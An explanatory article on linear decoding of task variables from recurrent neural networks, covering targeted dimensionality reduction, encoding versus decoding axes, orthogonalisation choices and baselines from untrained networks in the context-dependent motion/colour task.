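# Linear decoding of task variables from recurrent neural networks: what it shows about their computation and where it fails

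## What does it mean to read a task variable out of a recurrent network?

A recurrent neural network (RNN) is a network of simple units that feed back on one another, so its state at each moment depends on its previous state as well as on the current input. Researchers in neuroscience and machine learning train RNNs on tasks that unfold in time, for instance adding up noisy evidence and then reporting a choice. A task variable is a quantity that the task defines, such as the strength of a stimulus, the current cue, or the coming choice. To read one out of a trained network by linear decoding, a researcher records the activity of every unit over many trials and looks for a weighted sum of those activities that tracks the variable. Neuroscientists have long done this with recordings from brains. In work on artificial networks the same tool is usually called a "probe", and *Multilevel Interpretability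 Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) treats decoding models and probes as one method.

Fitting a linear decoder is easy, but inferring how the network does the task from a successful fit is harder. What we can infer depends on some details of what an RNN is.

### The network and its equation

Let $r(t)$ be the list of activities of all $N$ units at time $t$. The form most common in neuroscience, which Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, write out in slightly different symbols, is

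$$\tau \frac{dr}{dt} = -r + f(W r + W_{in} u + b), \qquad z = W_{out}\, r$$

The list $u(t)$ holds the external inputs, and the entries of $W_{in}$ are the strengths with which each input drives each unit. $W$ is the recurrent weight matrix: its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the strength with which unit $j$ drives unit $i$, positive for excitation and negative for inhibition. The offset $b$ is a constant push on each unit. The nonlinearity $f$ acts on each unit separately. Common choices are the rectifier, which replaces negative values by zero, and the hyperbolic tangent, which flattens out at plus and minus one. The term $-r$ is a leak: with nothing driving it, a unit's activity decays towards zero at a pace that the time constant $\tau$ sets. Finally $W_{out}$ turns the activities into the output $z$, and it does so linearly, as a weighted sum. (The network's own output is therefore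 already a linear decoder of a kind, one that training has fitted.)

A computer runs the equation in small steps of length $\Delta t$. Writing $\alpha$ for $\Delta t/\tau$, each step is

$$r_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\, r_t + \alpha f(W r_t + W_{in} u_{t+1} + b)$$

Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, use a time constant of 200 milliseconds and a time step of 40 milliseconds, so $\alpha$ is 0.2 and each new state is four-fifths old state and one-fifth new drive. They also add random noise inside $f$. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives the plain recurrent network familiar from machine learning. Some papers instead give each unit an internal state $x$ and send $f(x)$ to the other units. The two conventions describe much the same networks, but "the activity" can then mean either $x$ or $f(x)$, and a decoder fitted to one may find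 a different direction from a decoder fitted to the other.

Training starts from random weights. The researcher runs trials, compares $z$ with the correct answer, and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to reduce the error. This procedure doesn't specify how the network should get from input to answer. Yang and Wang therefore regard a trained network as the starting point for an analysis of how it works.

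### Activity space

The state of a network with $N$ units at any instant is a list of $N$ numbers. We can treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point in an $N$-dimensional space, called activity space (neuroscientists often say "state space"). The point moves over time, and its path is called a trajectory.

Vyas, Golub and colleagues (2020), in *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics*, introduce the idea with a pendulum. Its state consists of two numbers, position and velocity, which trace a loop when plotted against each other as the pendulum swings. An arrow drawn at each point of the plot shows where the state would go next, and together the arrows describe everything the pendulum can do by itself. A tap with a finger pushes the state off the path the arrows show for as long as the tap lasts. An RNN differs mainly in having more coordinates. Its weights determine the arrows,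 and an input changes them. A brief input acts like the tap. An input that stays on, such as a cue that lasts for the whole trial, keeps the arrows changed for as long as it is on, so the same starting point can lead somewhere else.

A direction in activity space is also a list of $N$ numbers, one per unit. To find how far the state lies along a direction $d$ of length 1, we multiply each unit's activity by the matching entry of $d$ and add the products. This gives a single number, $d \cdot r$, at each moment. Reading the activity of one unit is the special case in which $d$ has a one in that unit's place and zeros elsewhere.

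### A task with a switch in it

Much of the evidence about decoded directions comes from one task. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) gave this task to monkeys and, in simplified form, to an RNN. A cloud of dots appears on a screen. Some of the dots drift together to the left or right while the rest move at random. The dots are also mostly red or mostly green, independently of their motion. A cue determines whether motion or colour counts on that trial. In Langdon and Engel's version, rightward motion and red both indicate the choice "right", while leftward motion and green indicate "left".

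On a trial with weak leftward motion, strongly red dots and the cue "motion", the correct answer is "left". Red corresponds to "right", but colour is irrelevant on this trial and must not affect the answer. If the cue changes to "colour" and the dots stay the same, the correct answer becomes "right".

An RNN never sees any dots. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) uses an input list with four entries: a signed number for motion, a signed number for colour, and two entries for the cue, one of which is 1 and the other 0. With right and red as positive, and with strengths of the size used there, the trial above is

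$$u = (-0.009,\; 0.15,\; 1,\; 0)$$

The colour signal is more than sixteen times as strong as the motion signal, and the output must still be negative. For the first part of the trial, only the cue is on and the two sensory inputs are zero. In the version that Mante and colleagues trained, the sensory inputs also fluctuate around their average at each time step, so a single time step of a weak input carries almost no information and the network has to accumulate evidence over the trial. Formats vary (Langdon and Engel use six non-negative inputs and two outputs, one for each choice), but the network has to solve the same problem.

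That demand rules out a purely linear network. If $f$ left its input unchanged, the final output would be a fixed number times the motion input, plus a fixed number times the colour input, plus a contribution from the cue. The cue could shift the output up or down, but it could not change the multiplier on colour, which the task requires to be zero under one cue and positive under the other. So the cue has to work through the nonlinearity. Researchers want to find out how it does so, and a list of decodable variables does not show this.

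### Why look across the population

A single unit in a trained network, like a neuron in prefrontal cortex, may respond to motion, colour, cue and choice all at once, a property called mixed selectivity. As a result, we often can't sort the units into motion units and colour units and trace the connections between them.

Task variables can be read out even when every unit mixes them, as a made-up pair of units shows. Suppose the first unit's activity is motion plus colour, and the second's is motion minus colour. On the example trial, their activities are 0.141 and −0.159. We can't recover the motion strength from either activity alone, because countless combinations of motion and colour would give the same value. But half the sum of the two activities is −0.009, which is exactly the motion signal, and half the difference is 0.15, the colour signal. Each variable can be fully recovered along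 its own direction in activity space, and neither direction lines up with a single unit. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) explains more generally that rotating activity space spreads two signals from separate units across all of them but keeps the signals just as separate. The review *The geometry of cognition* (2026) likewise describes populations of mixed neurons that still support separate readouts for different variables.

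The made-up units mix their variables by addition, but mixing can also be nonlinear. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* defines nonlinear mixing as an interaction, where the response to a combination of features is not the sum of the responses to each. An example would be a unit that follows colour when the cue is "colour" and stays silent when the cue is "motion". Given the argument about linear networks above, we should expect such interactions somewhere in any network that solves the task, though they may be spread thinly over many units.

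### Regression and R-squared

Linear regression finds the direction from data. The researcher records the network's state $r$ and the true value of a variable, such as motion strength, on many trials, then finds the weights $w$ and constant $c$ that minimize the squared error between $w \cdot r + c$ and the true value, summed over trials. For a variable with two values, such as the cue, a linear classifier applies a threshold to the same kind of weighted sum. Regression can also run the other way, predicting each unit's activity from the task variables, as in the targeted dimensionality reduction of Mante and colleagues.

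R-squared measures how good the predictions are:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{sum of squared errors of the decoder}}{\text{sum of squared errors of always guessing the average}}$$

Suppose four trials have motion strengths of −2, −1, 1 and 2. Guessing the average, zero, gives squared errors of 4, 1, 1 and 4, which total 10. A decoder that predicts −1.5, −1.5, 0.5 and 2.5 is off by 0.5 on each trial, so its squared errors total 1 and its R-squared is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. R-squared is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average. It should be computed on trials that weren't used to fit the decoder, because a regression with enough units can match almost any set of numbers it was fitted to. On new trials, a bad decoder can score below 0.

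The denominator of R-squared measures variation only in the task variable, so an R-squared of 0.9 for motion means that the decoder accounts for 90% of the variation in motion strength. Motion could still account for only 1% of the variation in the network's activity.

### Decodable, used, explained

Suppose the decoder predicts colour well on trials where the cue is "motion". People who then say that the network "represents" colour tend to make three different claims at once.

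The weakest claim is that colour is decodable, meaning that some fixed weighted sum of the activities predicts it on new trials. This claim concerns the correlation between states and stimuli, and the R-squared on new trials is direct evidence for it. *Cognitive computational neuroscience* (2018) distinguishes decoding from representation in brain recordings. Successful decoding shows that a region contains the information. Saying that the region represents the information adds the claim that it serves to inform whatever receives the region's signals.

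That addition is the claim that the network uses the direction, meaning that its later behaviour depends on activity along it. The equation shows how a variable can be decodable without being used. If the colour input strongly drives a direction $d$ for which $W d$ and $W_{out}\, d$ are both zero, a decoder can easily read colour from it. Yet extra activity along $d$ would change neither the recurrent drive $W r$ nor the output. It would be multiplied by $1-\alpha$ at each step, so with $\alpha$ at 0.2, about a tenth would remain after ten steps, and nothing else in the network would have changed. Real networks will seldom contain a direction this isolated, but the decoder's score would be the same whether or not the choice depended on $d$. To tell these cases apart, one has to remove or add activity along $d$ and see whether the choices change. Saha and colleagues similarly separate how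 a population encodes its features from the causal question of whether disrupting one computation leaves another intact, which the encoding does not settle.

A claim that a network uses a variable must also specify when and for what purpose. To do the context-dependent task well, a network has to let colour influence its choice under one cue and prevent it from doing so under the other. A network can therefore behave correctly on motion trials even if colour is decodable but has no effect on the choice. The task is useful here largely because the irrelevant input may be information that a network carries but does not act on.

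A network can also use a variable that a linear decoder cannot recover. For example, if a unit's activity equalled the colour signal under one cue and its negative under the other, a linear decoder could not recover colour from that unit over a balanced set of trials, but later stages with access to the cue could.

The strongest claim is that we know the mechanism that turns the inputs and cue into a choice. If removing the colour direction ruins performance on colour trials, the network uses colour on those trials, but we still don't know why colour stops mattering on motion trials. Perhaps the cue inhibits the colour signal before it reaches the units that drive the choice. Or the signal might arrive at full strength, but the recurrent weights make it die out without affecting the accumulated evidence. In both cases, removing the colour direction would impair performance on colour trials,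 and a decoder might well find some colour information on motion trials. To explain the computation, we have to identify which of these happens, in terms of the weights, and predict the effects of untried changes, such as weakening one particular pattern of connections. Langdon and Engel add that a good fit to the activity does not by itself guarantee that a model has captured the right mechanism. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) states that decoding "reveals the products, not the process of brain computation".

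### Why trained networks are a good place to check

These claims are hard to distinguish in an animal. Mante and colleagues recorded most of their neurons in separate sessions and pooled them afterwards, as is normal for such experiments, and they could not measure the connections between those neurons. In an RNN, a researcher can see every weight and every unit's activity at every time step. They can delete units, silence them briefly, cut the connections between two groups, or push the state along any direction. They can also run the same trial with and without the push, using identical noise, so any difference in the output is due to the push. And because training takes little compute, they can train many networks on the same task and check whether a finding holds for more than one of them.

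When a decoder picks out a direction in an RNN, researchers can test whether the direction matters. But access to the network's weights does not by itself explain how the network works. Langdon and Engel's main networks have only 50 units, which already makes 2,500 recurrent weights, and inspecting the weight matrix does not reveal how the cue stops colour from affecting the output. Researchers have to extract a mechanism from the matrix, and they have proposed more than one for the context-dependent task.

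## How is a task axis fitted, and which choices change it?

Mante and colleagues used targeted dimensionality reduction (TDR) to find four directions in the activity space of 1,402 recorded units, one each for choice, motion, colour and context. Most of the units mixed several of these signals. TDR is based on ordinary linear regressions, one for each unit at each time. The remaining steps clean up the regression results, and the choices made in those steps can change an axis's direction substantially.

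### The procedure

Take one unit $i$ and one time $t$ in the trial. The unit's activity at that time varies from trial to trial, and the first step describes this variation as a weighted sum of the task variables. On trial $k$,

$$r_{i,t}(k) = \beta^{ch}_{i,t}\,\text{choice}(k) + \beta^{mo}_{i,t}\,\text{motion}(k) + \beta^{co}_{i,t}\,\text{colour}(k) + \beta^{cx}_{i,t}\,\text{context}(k) + \beta^{0}_{i,t}$$

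Choice and context take the values +1 and −1, while motion and colour are signed strengths. Each coefficient, fitted by least squares, is the change in the unit's activity when one variable increases by 1 and the other three stay fixed. The constant $\beta^0$ absorbs activity common to all trials at time $t$, such as a general rise during the trial, so the task axes don't capture it. Mante and colleagues ran this regression on all trials from both contexts, including errors.

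The coefficients for a variable $v$ at time $t$, one per unit, form a vector $b_{v,t}$ with $N$ entries, which defines a direction in activity space. This direction is the variable's encoding axis at that time, the pattern across units that grows as the variable grows.

With a limited number of trials, part of every coefficient is noise. To reduce it, Mante and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activity varies most, in descending order. They did not apply it to single trials. For every combination of choice, motion, colour and context they averaged the activity over correct trials, which cancels much of the trial-to-trial noise, and they treated each time point of each average as one sample. They kept the first 12 components, $p_1$ to $p_{12}$, and discarded the part of each coefficient vector that lay outside them:

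$$\tilde b_{v,t} = \sum_{j=1}^{12} (p_j \cdot b_{v,t})\, p_j$$

There is still one vector $\tilde b_{v,t}$ for each variable $v$ and time $t$. The fourth step keeps only the longest vector for each variable, written $b_v$, which comes from the time when the variable has its largest overall effect on the population.

These four vectors are generally not at right angles to each other, and the fifth step makes them so. The first vector only gets rescaled to length 1. The second loses its component along the first before rescaling:

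$$a_1 = \frac{b_1}{|b_1|}, \qquad a_2 = \frac{b_2 - (a_1 \cdot b_2)\, a_1}{|b_2 - (a_1 \cdot b_2)\, a_1|}$$

The third axis loses its components along both earlier axes, and so on. Finally, one takes the average activity $\bar r_c(t)$ for each condition $c$ and computes $a_v \cdot \bar r_c(t)$ over time. Plotting the values for different axes against each other gives the trajectories that made the method popular.

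Mante and colleagues checked the procedure in two ways that are worth copying. First, they split the trials in half and ran the analysis on each half. Trajectories from one half accounted for 94% of the variance in those from the other, and the coefficients agreed closely once PCA had reduced the noise. Second, they simulated populations in which every unit mixed motion evidence, colour evidence and accumulated evidence along directions fixed in advance, and TDR recovered trajectories with the geometry they had built in.

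For RNNs, a shorter version is in use. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, regress each unit's internal state $x$ on the strengths of two stimulus features, the context, and the value of the network's output when the stimulus ends. If the matrix $F$ has one row per variable and one column per trial, and $x_{i,t}$ lists the unit's state at time $t$ on every trial, the coefficients are

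$$\beta_{i,t} = (F F^{T})^{-1} F\, x_{i,t}$$

They take the coefficients at the one time when the whole array of them, over units and variables, is largest, and use the resulting vectors without PCA or orthogonalisation. The variable with the largest coefficients therefore largely determines the time at which all the others are measured. Their equation, as written, also has no constant term, so a unit's constant activity can contribute to the coefficient of any variable whose average isn't zero, such as an output that is zero on some trials and positive on the rest. These choices need not cause problems in a simulated network with plenty of trials, but "the choice axis" in two papers may well refer to axes constructed in different ways.

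### Regressing in the other direction

A linear decoder runs the regression the other way, from all the units to one variable. It doesn't necessarily find the same direction as TDR. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) shows this with a two-unit example, in which the units are measurement channels and there is a disturbance that might be a heartbeat.

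Suppose unit 1's activity is $s + n$ and unit 2's is $n$, where $s$ is the task variable, $n$ is an independent disturbance, and both have mean 0 and variance 1. Regressing each unit on $s$ gives slopes of 1 and 0, so the encoding axis is $(1, 0)$. For decoding, the best linear estimate of $s$ from unit 1 alone is half its activity. The error is then $(s-n)/2$, which has variance 0.5, so R-squared is 0.5. Unit 2 alone gives an R-squared of 0. But subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 recovers $s$ exactly, so the decoding axis is $(1, -1)$, with an R-squared of 1. The two decoding weights are equal in size, even though unit 2's activity doesn't depend on $s$.

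In general, let $C$ be the covariance matrix of the units (how much each varies, and how much each pair varies together) and let $c$ list each unit's covariance with $s$. Then

$$a = \frac{c}{\operatorname{var}(s)}, \qquad w = C^{-1} c$$

where $a$ is the encoding axis for a single variable and $w$ the decoding axis. In the example,

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad c = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

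and multiplying out gives $w = (1, -1)$. The two axes point the same way if all units vary equally and independently of each other, since $C$ is then just a number times the identity matrix. In a recurrent network, where units drive one another, that would be a strange accident.

Haufe and colleagues also use the formula in reverse, recovering the encoding pattern from a fitted decoder $w$ with output $\hat s = w \cdot r$ as $a = C w / \operatorname{var}(\hat s)$. In this example, the result is again $(1, 0)$. The calculation needs only the decoder and the activity it was fitted to, and takes little extra computation.

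A linear classifier can even give an uninformative unit more weight than an informative one. In a second example, Haufe and colleagues separate two classes whose averages differ only in channel 1. The noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, and the best linear classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. Channel 2 alone has a correlation of only 0.04 with the class label. The classifier's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the label, compared with 0.83 for channel 1 alone.

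A TDR plot may therefore understate how well a variable can be read out. Projecting the state onto $(1, 0)$ gives $s + n$, with half its variance coming from the disturbance, although an axis 45 degrees away reads out $s$ perfectly. Conversely, the decoding axis can be mistaken for the direction in which the state moves when $s$ changes. Raising $s$ by one moves the state by $(1, 0)$, so imitating a stronger stimulus by adding activity requires pushing along that direction.

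Mante and colleagues had little choice about which regression to use. They recorded units in separate sessions, so they could not subtract unit 2's disturbance from unit 1's at the same moment. Condition averages don't solve this, because if $n$ is noise, averaging leaves $(s, 0)$, and one can no longer tell that unit 2 would have been useful. In an RNN, a researcher can compute both axes and should say which one a figure shows.

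### What a weight allows us to conclude

Haufe and colleagues give the example of a surgeon deciding where tissue can be cut without damaging some function. A map of decoding weights could mislead the surgeon, because weights can be large where the signal is absent and small where it is present. In an encoding pattern, the size and sign of an entry show how strongly and in which direction the signal appears at that place.

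That only describes where a signal appears. In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) found that what it implies about causes depends on whether the variable comes before or after the activity. The experimenter sets the stimuli, motion and colour, at random, so if a unit's activity depends on motion, motion must be affecting the unit. The choice comes after the activity, so a unit that correlates with it may help to produce it, or may only receive a copy of the signal from another unit that does. In the table, "encoding" means that the unit's activity depends on the variable, and "decoding" means that the unit still helps to predict the variable when all other units are known.

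| Result for a unit | Variable is a stimulus | Variable is the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding: yes | The stimulus affects the unit | The unit may be a cause, or may share one with the choice |
| Encoding: no | The stimulus does not affect it | The unit is not a cause |
| Decoding alone: yes or no | Nothing follows | Nothing follows |
| Encoding yes, decoding no | The effect runs through other units | The unit is not a direct cause |
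| Encoding no, decoding yes | The unit helps to remove unrelated variation | The same |

Unit 2 in the example belongs in the last row. Weichwald and colleagues call such a feature "brain state context" and object to treating it as a nuisance, because it shows that the unit shares some source of variation with the others. Features in the row above can also be informative. In EEG recordings from 18 people who were told either to rest or to plan a reach, the researchers found rhythms in higher cortical areas that depended on the instruction but added nothing to decoding it. They concluded that the instruction reached those areas only through other cortical processes.

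These rules assume that variables are independent only when the causal structure makes them so, which can fail in a trained RNN without noise. If motion drives two units identically, neither adds information about motion once the other is known, so the rules would wrongly class both as indirect effects. Linear regression also detects only linear dependence, so it can miss a unit whose response to colour changes sign with the cue. And because units feed back on each other, each variable has to be a unit's activity at a particular time.

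### When choice and evidence go together

The term $(F F^T)^{-1}$ in the regression formula separates the effects of variables that tend to occur together. In the context-dependent task, the choice and the relevant input must occur together, because a network or monkey that does the task well chooses according to that input.

Monkey A's average motion strengths were 5, 15 and 50 percent, in either direction. If each occurs equally often and we consider only correct trials in the motion context, the choice is the sign of the motion, and its correlation with signed motion strength is 0.77. When both are regressors, a correlation of $\rho$ multiplies the sampling variance of the motion coefficient by $1/(1-\rho^2)$, which is about 2.5 here. With only one motion strength, the correlation would be 1, and no amount of data could separate the effects of choice and motion.

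Pooling the two contexts halves the correlation between motion and choice to 0.39 and lowers the factor to about 1.2, because on correct trials in the colour context motion points towards the chosen target as often as away from it. Error trials also help, since on those the choice and the relevant input disagree. Keeping only correct trials, or fitting each context separately, loses some of this benefit. A well-trained RNN may make hardly any errors, and separating motion from choice then depends on pooling the contexts and having several stimulus strengths.

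Leaving choice out of the regression does not solve the problem. A unit whose activity equals the choice, +1 or −1, still has a slope of about 2.5 when regressed on motion alone in the trials above, and a decoder could predict motion strength from it with an R-squared of 0.59. The slope reflects a real effect of motion on the unit through the decision, but the unit is not part of the incoming motion signal. Similarly, in recordings from trained animals, Zhang and Zador (2023) could decode the "stimulus" during the choice period because stimulus and choice were so strongly correlated.

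*Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* (Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues, 2020) gives a single-neuron example of the same problem. Monkeys accepted or rejected offers of 0 to 8 drops of juice in exchange for a few seconds of steady fixation. Later in the trial, one neuron fired more when the monkey rejected an offer. Because the monkeys rejected small offers more often, the neuron's response to offer size seemed to reverse sign during the trial.

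Including choice in the regression can give a unit a motion coefficient even when it carries no motion signal, a side effect that papers using TDR rarely discuss. Suppose a unit carries only random fluctuations $n$ that influence the network's final output, $z = \text{motion} + n$. Regressing the unit on motion alone gives a coefficient of zero. But since $n = z - \text{motion}$, regressing it on both motion and choice (here $z$) gives coefficients of −1 for motion and 1 for choice, because at a fixed output, stronger motion must go with a smaller $n$. The rule that a stimulus's encoding weight indicates a causal effect therefore holds for regressions on the stimulus alone, but not automatically for TDR's motion coefficient. Where this matters, one can fit the motion coefficient with and without choice and check whether the axis changes.

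### The order of orthogonalisation, and monkey F

Making the axes orthogonal ensures that no part of the activity is counted twice, but the analyst must decide which axis to fix first, and that axis takes the overlap. Suppose the choice vector is $(1, 0)$ and the colour vector is $(0.8, 0.6)$, so that colour produces mostly the same pattern as choice. If the choice axis is fixed first, the colour axis becomes $(0, 1)$, and a colour signal of size 1 measures 0.6 along the colour axis and 0.8 along the choice axis. If the colour axis is fixed first, the choice axis becomes $(0.6, -0.8)$, and a choice signal of size 1 measures 0.6 along the choice axis and 0.8 along the colour axis.

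The two axes span the same plane in either order, so changing the order can change conclusions about single axes but not about the plane as a whole. Each axis excludes the patterns of variables that came before it but can still pick up those of later variables, so only the last axis is free of all the others. Putting each variable last in turn would treat them all equally, but the resulting axes would no longer be orthogonal and would become very sensitive to noise when the original vectors nearly coincide.

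In monkey F, the second of the two animals in the study by Mante and colleagues, the coefficients for colour and choice were strongly correlated across units. After orthogonalisation, the colour axis explained only a small fraction of the variance in activity. We would expect this if the choice axis came first in the orthogonalisation and kept the component it shared with the colour axis. If the colour axis had come first, the choice axis would have lost that component.

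More data would probably not have separated colour from choice in monkey F, because the coefficients were much the same in both halves of the trials. The built-in correlation between evidence and choice doesn't seem to fully explain the overlap either, since it applied equally to motion in monkey F and colour in monkey A, and both of those separated from choice. So the colour and choice patterns may really be similar in monkey F. Colour may reach prefrontal cortex already as a signal favouring one of the choices, as one would expect if earlier areas had filtered out colour when it was irrelevant. But a weak colour signal also appeared along the leftover colour axis in both contexts. Mante and colleagues called the colour signal equivocal and neither accepted nor rejected early filtering for it.

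Readers can easily miss this ambiguity when an RNN study reports only orthogonalised axes, because orthogonalising makes the correlation between them zero. The raw vectors have to be compared before they are orthogonalised. Kimmel and colleagues compare them against a sensible benchmark, the correlation expected if both were noisy measurements of one axis. They call the axes separable if the observed correlation is reliably closer to zero than this benchmark. Axes that pass this test can still overlap a good deal.

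### Noise reduction and time

Any method that suppresses noise in the fit also changes the direction of the fitted axis. Decoders usually use ridge regression, which adds a penalty $\lambda |w|^2$ to the average squared error to discourage large weights. The solution becomes $w = (C + \lambda I)^{-1} c$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. In the two-unit example, $\lambda = 1$ gives $w = (0.4, -0.2)$. The two weights were equal in size without the penalty, but now the weight on unit 2 is half the size of the weight on unit 1, and R-squared has dropped from 1 to 0.6. With $\lambda = 10$, the weight on unit 1 is 11 times the size of the weight on unit 2. As the penalty grows, the decoding axis turns towards the encoding axis, so two decoders for the same variable in the same network can point in different directions because of their penalties. Researchers usually choose $\lambda$ for the best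 predictions on new trials, which is reasonable for prediction but doesn't make the weights easier to interpret.

PCA can do something similar to encoding axes, depending on the data it is fitted to. If $n$ in the example is trial-to-trial noise, the condition averages are $(s, 0)$, the first principal component is $(1, 0)$, and projecting onto it leaves the encoding axis unchanged. If $n$ is instead another task variable, such as colour, averaging within conditions no longer removes it, and the first component is roughly $(0.85, 0.53)$. Keeping only that component would turn the encoding axis for $s$ from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.72, 0.45)$, and unit 2 would seem to carry $s$, which never reaches it. A decoder for $s$ that could use only this component would have an R-squared of 0.28. The example exaggerates the problem, because twelve components for four variables leave much more room than one for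 two. A simulated network can supply as many trials as needed, so the simplest course there is to skip the PCA step or to check that the axes don't change when more components are kept.

TDR takes each axis from the moment when its regression vector is longest, then uses that axis for the whole trial. If the motion signal moved from one set of units to another, its projection onto the fixed axis would rise and fall, and the plot would look as if the signal had come and gone. To test for this, Mante and colleagues refitted the motion, colour and context axes at every time during the 750 milliseconds of moving dots. The refitted axes explained about as much variance as the fixed ones, with a similar time course, so the fixed axes were adequate for their data. A smaller problem is that noise adds to a vector's length, so choosing the longest vector somewhat favours times when the estimate is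 poor. This is a reason to reduce noise before choosing the time.

Kimmel and colleagues fit both kinds of axis. Their static axes come from periods chosen in advance on the basis of the task: the half second in which the offer is visible for offer size, and the period of sustained fixation for choice and expected reward. Their dynamic axes come from each time bin separately. Along the static axis for offer size, the signal appeared quickly and was gone within 1.5 seconds. The dynamic axes are needed to tell whether such a signal has vanished or moved elsewhere, and in general they showed patterns that held steady while a variable was relevant and then changed abruptly at the next event in the task. (For codes that rotate continuously there are model-based versions of TDR.)

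### Two later methods

Kimmel and colleagues fit the static axes with a method they call optimal TDR. It regresses condition averages instead of single trials and makes the axes orthogonal during the fit rather than afterwards, so the result does not depend on the order of the variables. But if two patterns overlap heavily, the orthogonality constraint shifts both axes away from where an unconstrained fit would put them. For this reason, Kimmel and colleagues use the orthogonal axes only to project activity, and use unconstrained axes to compare axes with each other or examine the coefficients of single units.

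Demixed PCA starts from averages too. For a variable $v$, it averages the activity over everything except $v$ and time, which leaves a table $X_v$ of the activity that depends on $v$ alone. It then looks for a few directions in the full activity $X$ from which this table can be rebuilt, by minimising

$$\| X_v - F_v D_v X \|^2$$

The rows of $D_v$ are decoding axes and the columns of $F_v$ are encoding axes. In the two-unit example, with $n$ averaged out of $X_s$, the solution is $D = (1, -1)$ and $F = (1, 0)$, with zero error. The method therefore returns both axes separately. A reviewer of *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* pointed out that the method is essentially reduced-rank regression, a known technique, applied to each variable in turn. The reviewer also thought that the method's results did not look very different from those of earlier methods.

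TDR gives each variable one axis and assumes that activity grows in proportion to the variable's strength. Demixed PCA allows several axes per variable and doesn't make that assumption, so it can capture, for example, units that respond only to strong motion. But it needs data for every combination of the variables. In the motion context, no correct trial combines rightward motion with the choice "left", so there is no average for that combination. TDR can still be fitted without it because it assumes that the effects of choice and motion are linear and add up.

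## When does a decoding score mislead about what the network represents?

A decoding score can be high for a variable that training did nothing to make the network encode, and low for one that the network carries throughout the trial. Scoring the decoder on new trials guards against overfitting, the simplest cause of misleading scores, but not against the other causes.

### Fitting random labels

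Give each of 201 trials a random number as its label, and regress the labels on the activity of 100 units. The labels have nothing to do with the network, but R-squared on those trials will average 0.5. After we subtract their mean, the 201 labels form a vector with 200 independent directions in which to vary. The regression can match whatever part of that vector lies in the 100 directions that the units' activities span, and a random vector has on average half its squared length there. With $p$ units and $n$ trials, as long as $n$ is larger than $p$,

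$$E[R^2] = \frac{p}{n-1}$$

With 101 trials the fit is perfect, and it takes 1,001 trials to bring the average down to 0.1.

On new trials, the same decoder does worse than guessing the average label. If the activity is Gaussian, the decoder's expected squared error in the 201-trial case is about twice the variance of the labels, which makes R-squared about −1. The test has to use whole trials that were left out of the fitting. In a network with $\alpha$ at 0.2, four-fifths of each state is left over from the previous one, so a decoder fitted to steps 30 and 32 of a trial will do well on step 31 just because the three states are nearly the same.

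### What a network carries before training

Orhan and Pitkow (2019), in *Improved Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks with Sequential Non-Normal Dynamics*, ran untrained networks of 100 units. They fed in a new random number at each of 100 time steps, then tried to recover the first number from the final state by linear regression. The recovery was perfect in linear networks without noise.

One design is a chain in which each unit passes its activity to the next with a gain of 1.01. The input enters at the first unit, so at step 100 the last unit holds only the first number, at about 2.7 times its original size. In the other design, the recurrent weights apply a random rotation to the whole state, with the same gain. All 100 numbers are then mixed across all the units, but a regression can still separate them because each lies along its own direction and 100 units are enough to tell them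 apart.

Recovery got worse when Orhan and Pitkow added noise or made the units nonlinear, and it worsened more in the rotating network, where inputs from different times interfere with each other. They computed R-squared on the same 250 trials they used for fitting. By the formula above, a network that retained no information about the first number would still score about 0.40, so we should compare the partial scores with 0.40, not zero.

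Here the network could remember an input from 100 steps back without any training. Much of what one might decode in the context-dependent task doesn't require training either. Before training, the input weights are random, so motion, colour and the cue each push the state along a random direction. In a space of 50 or 100 dimensions, a few random directions hardly overlap, so a decoder should find all three variables in an untrained network. Decoding the irrelevant colour from a trained network is therefore no evidence that training made it decodable.

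Even the correct choice is partly decodable before the network has learned to compute it. A classifier that sees only the signs of motion and colour, not the cue, is right whenever the two agree. If the signs are balanced, they agree on half the trials, and guessing gets half of the others right, for an accuracy of 75%. Untrained nonlinear units that mix the cue with the stimuli can push this higher. Comparing an accuracy of 80% for the choice with a baseline of 50% therefore overstates the evidence that the network has learned to compute it.

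Recent probing studies of other kinds of network have had the same problem. A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, probed a network that designs molecules step by step and decoded many chemical properties from its internal states. A randomly initialised network of the same architecture gave essentially the same scores, with a difference of 0.005 for drug-likeness. The properties were decodable because of how the architecture takes in atoms and bonds. They also ran the probes directly on simple counts and fingerprints of the molecules, without a network. The counterpart for an RNN would be a decoder given only the inputs, summed over the trial.

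*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test. (The title refers to a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses to photographs in a dead fish, because the analysis didn't correct for testing many places at once.) One applies the whole analysis to $B$ networks with random weights, notes the score $T_b$ of each, and computes

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{obs}\}}{B + 1}$$

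where $T_{obs}$ is the score of the trained network and the numerator counts the random networks that do at least as well. With 20 random networks the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099. For RNNs of the size that neuroscientists use, this is cheap.

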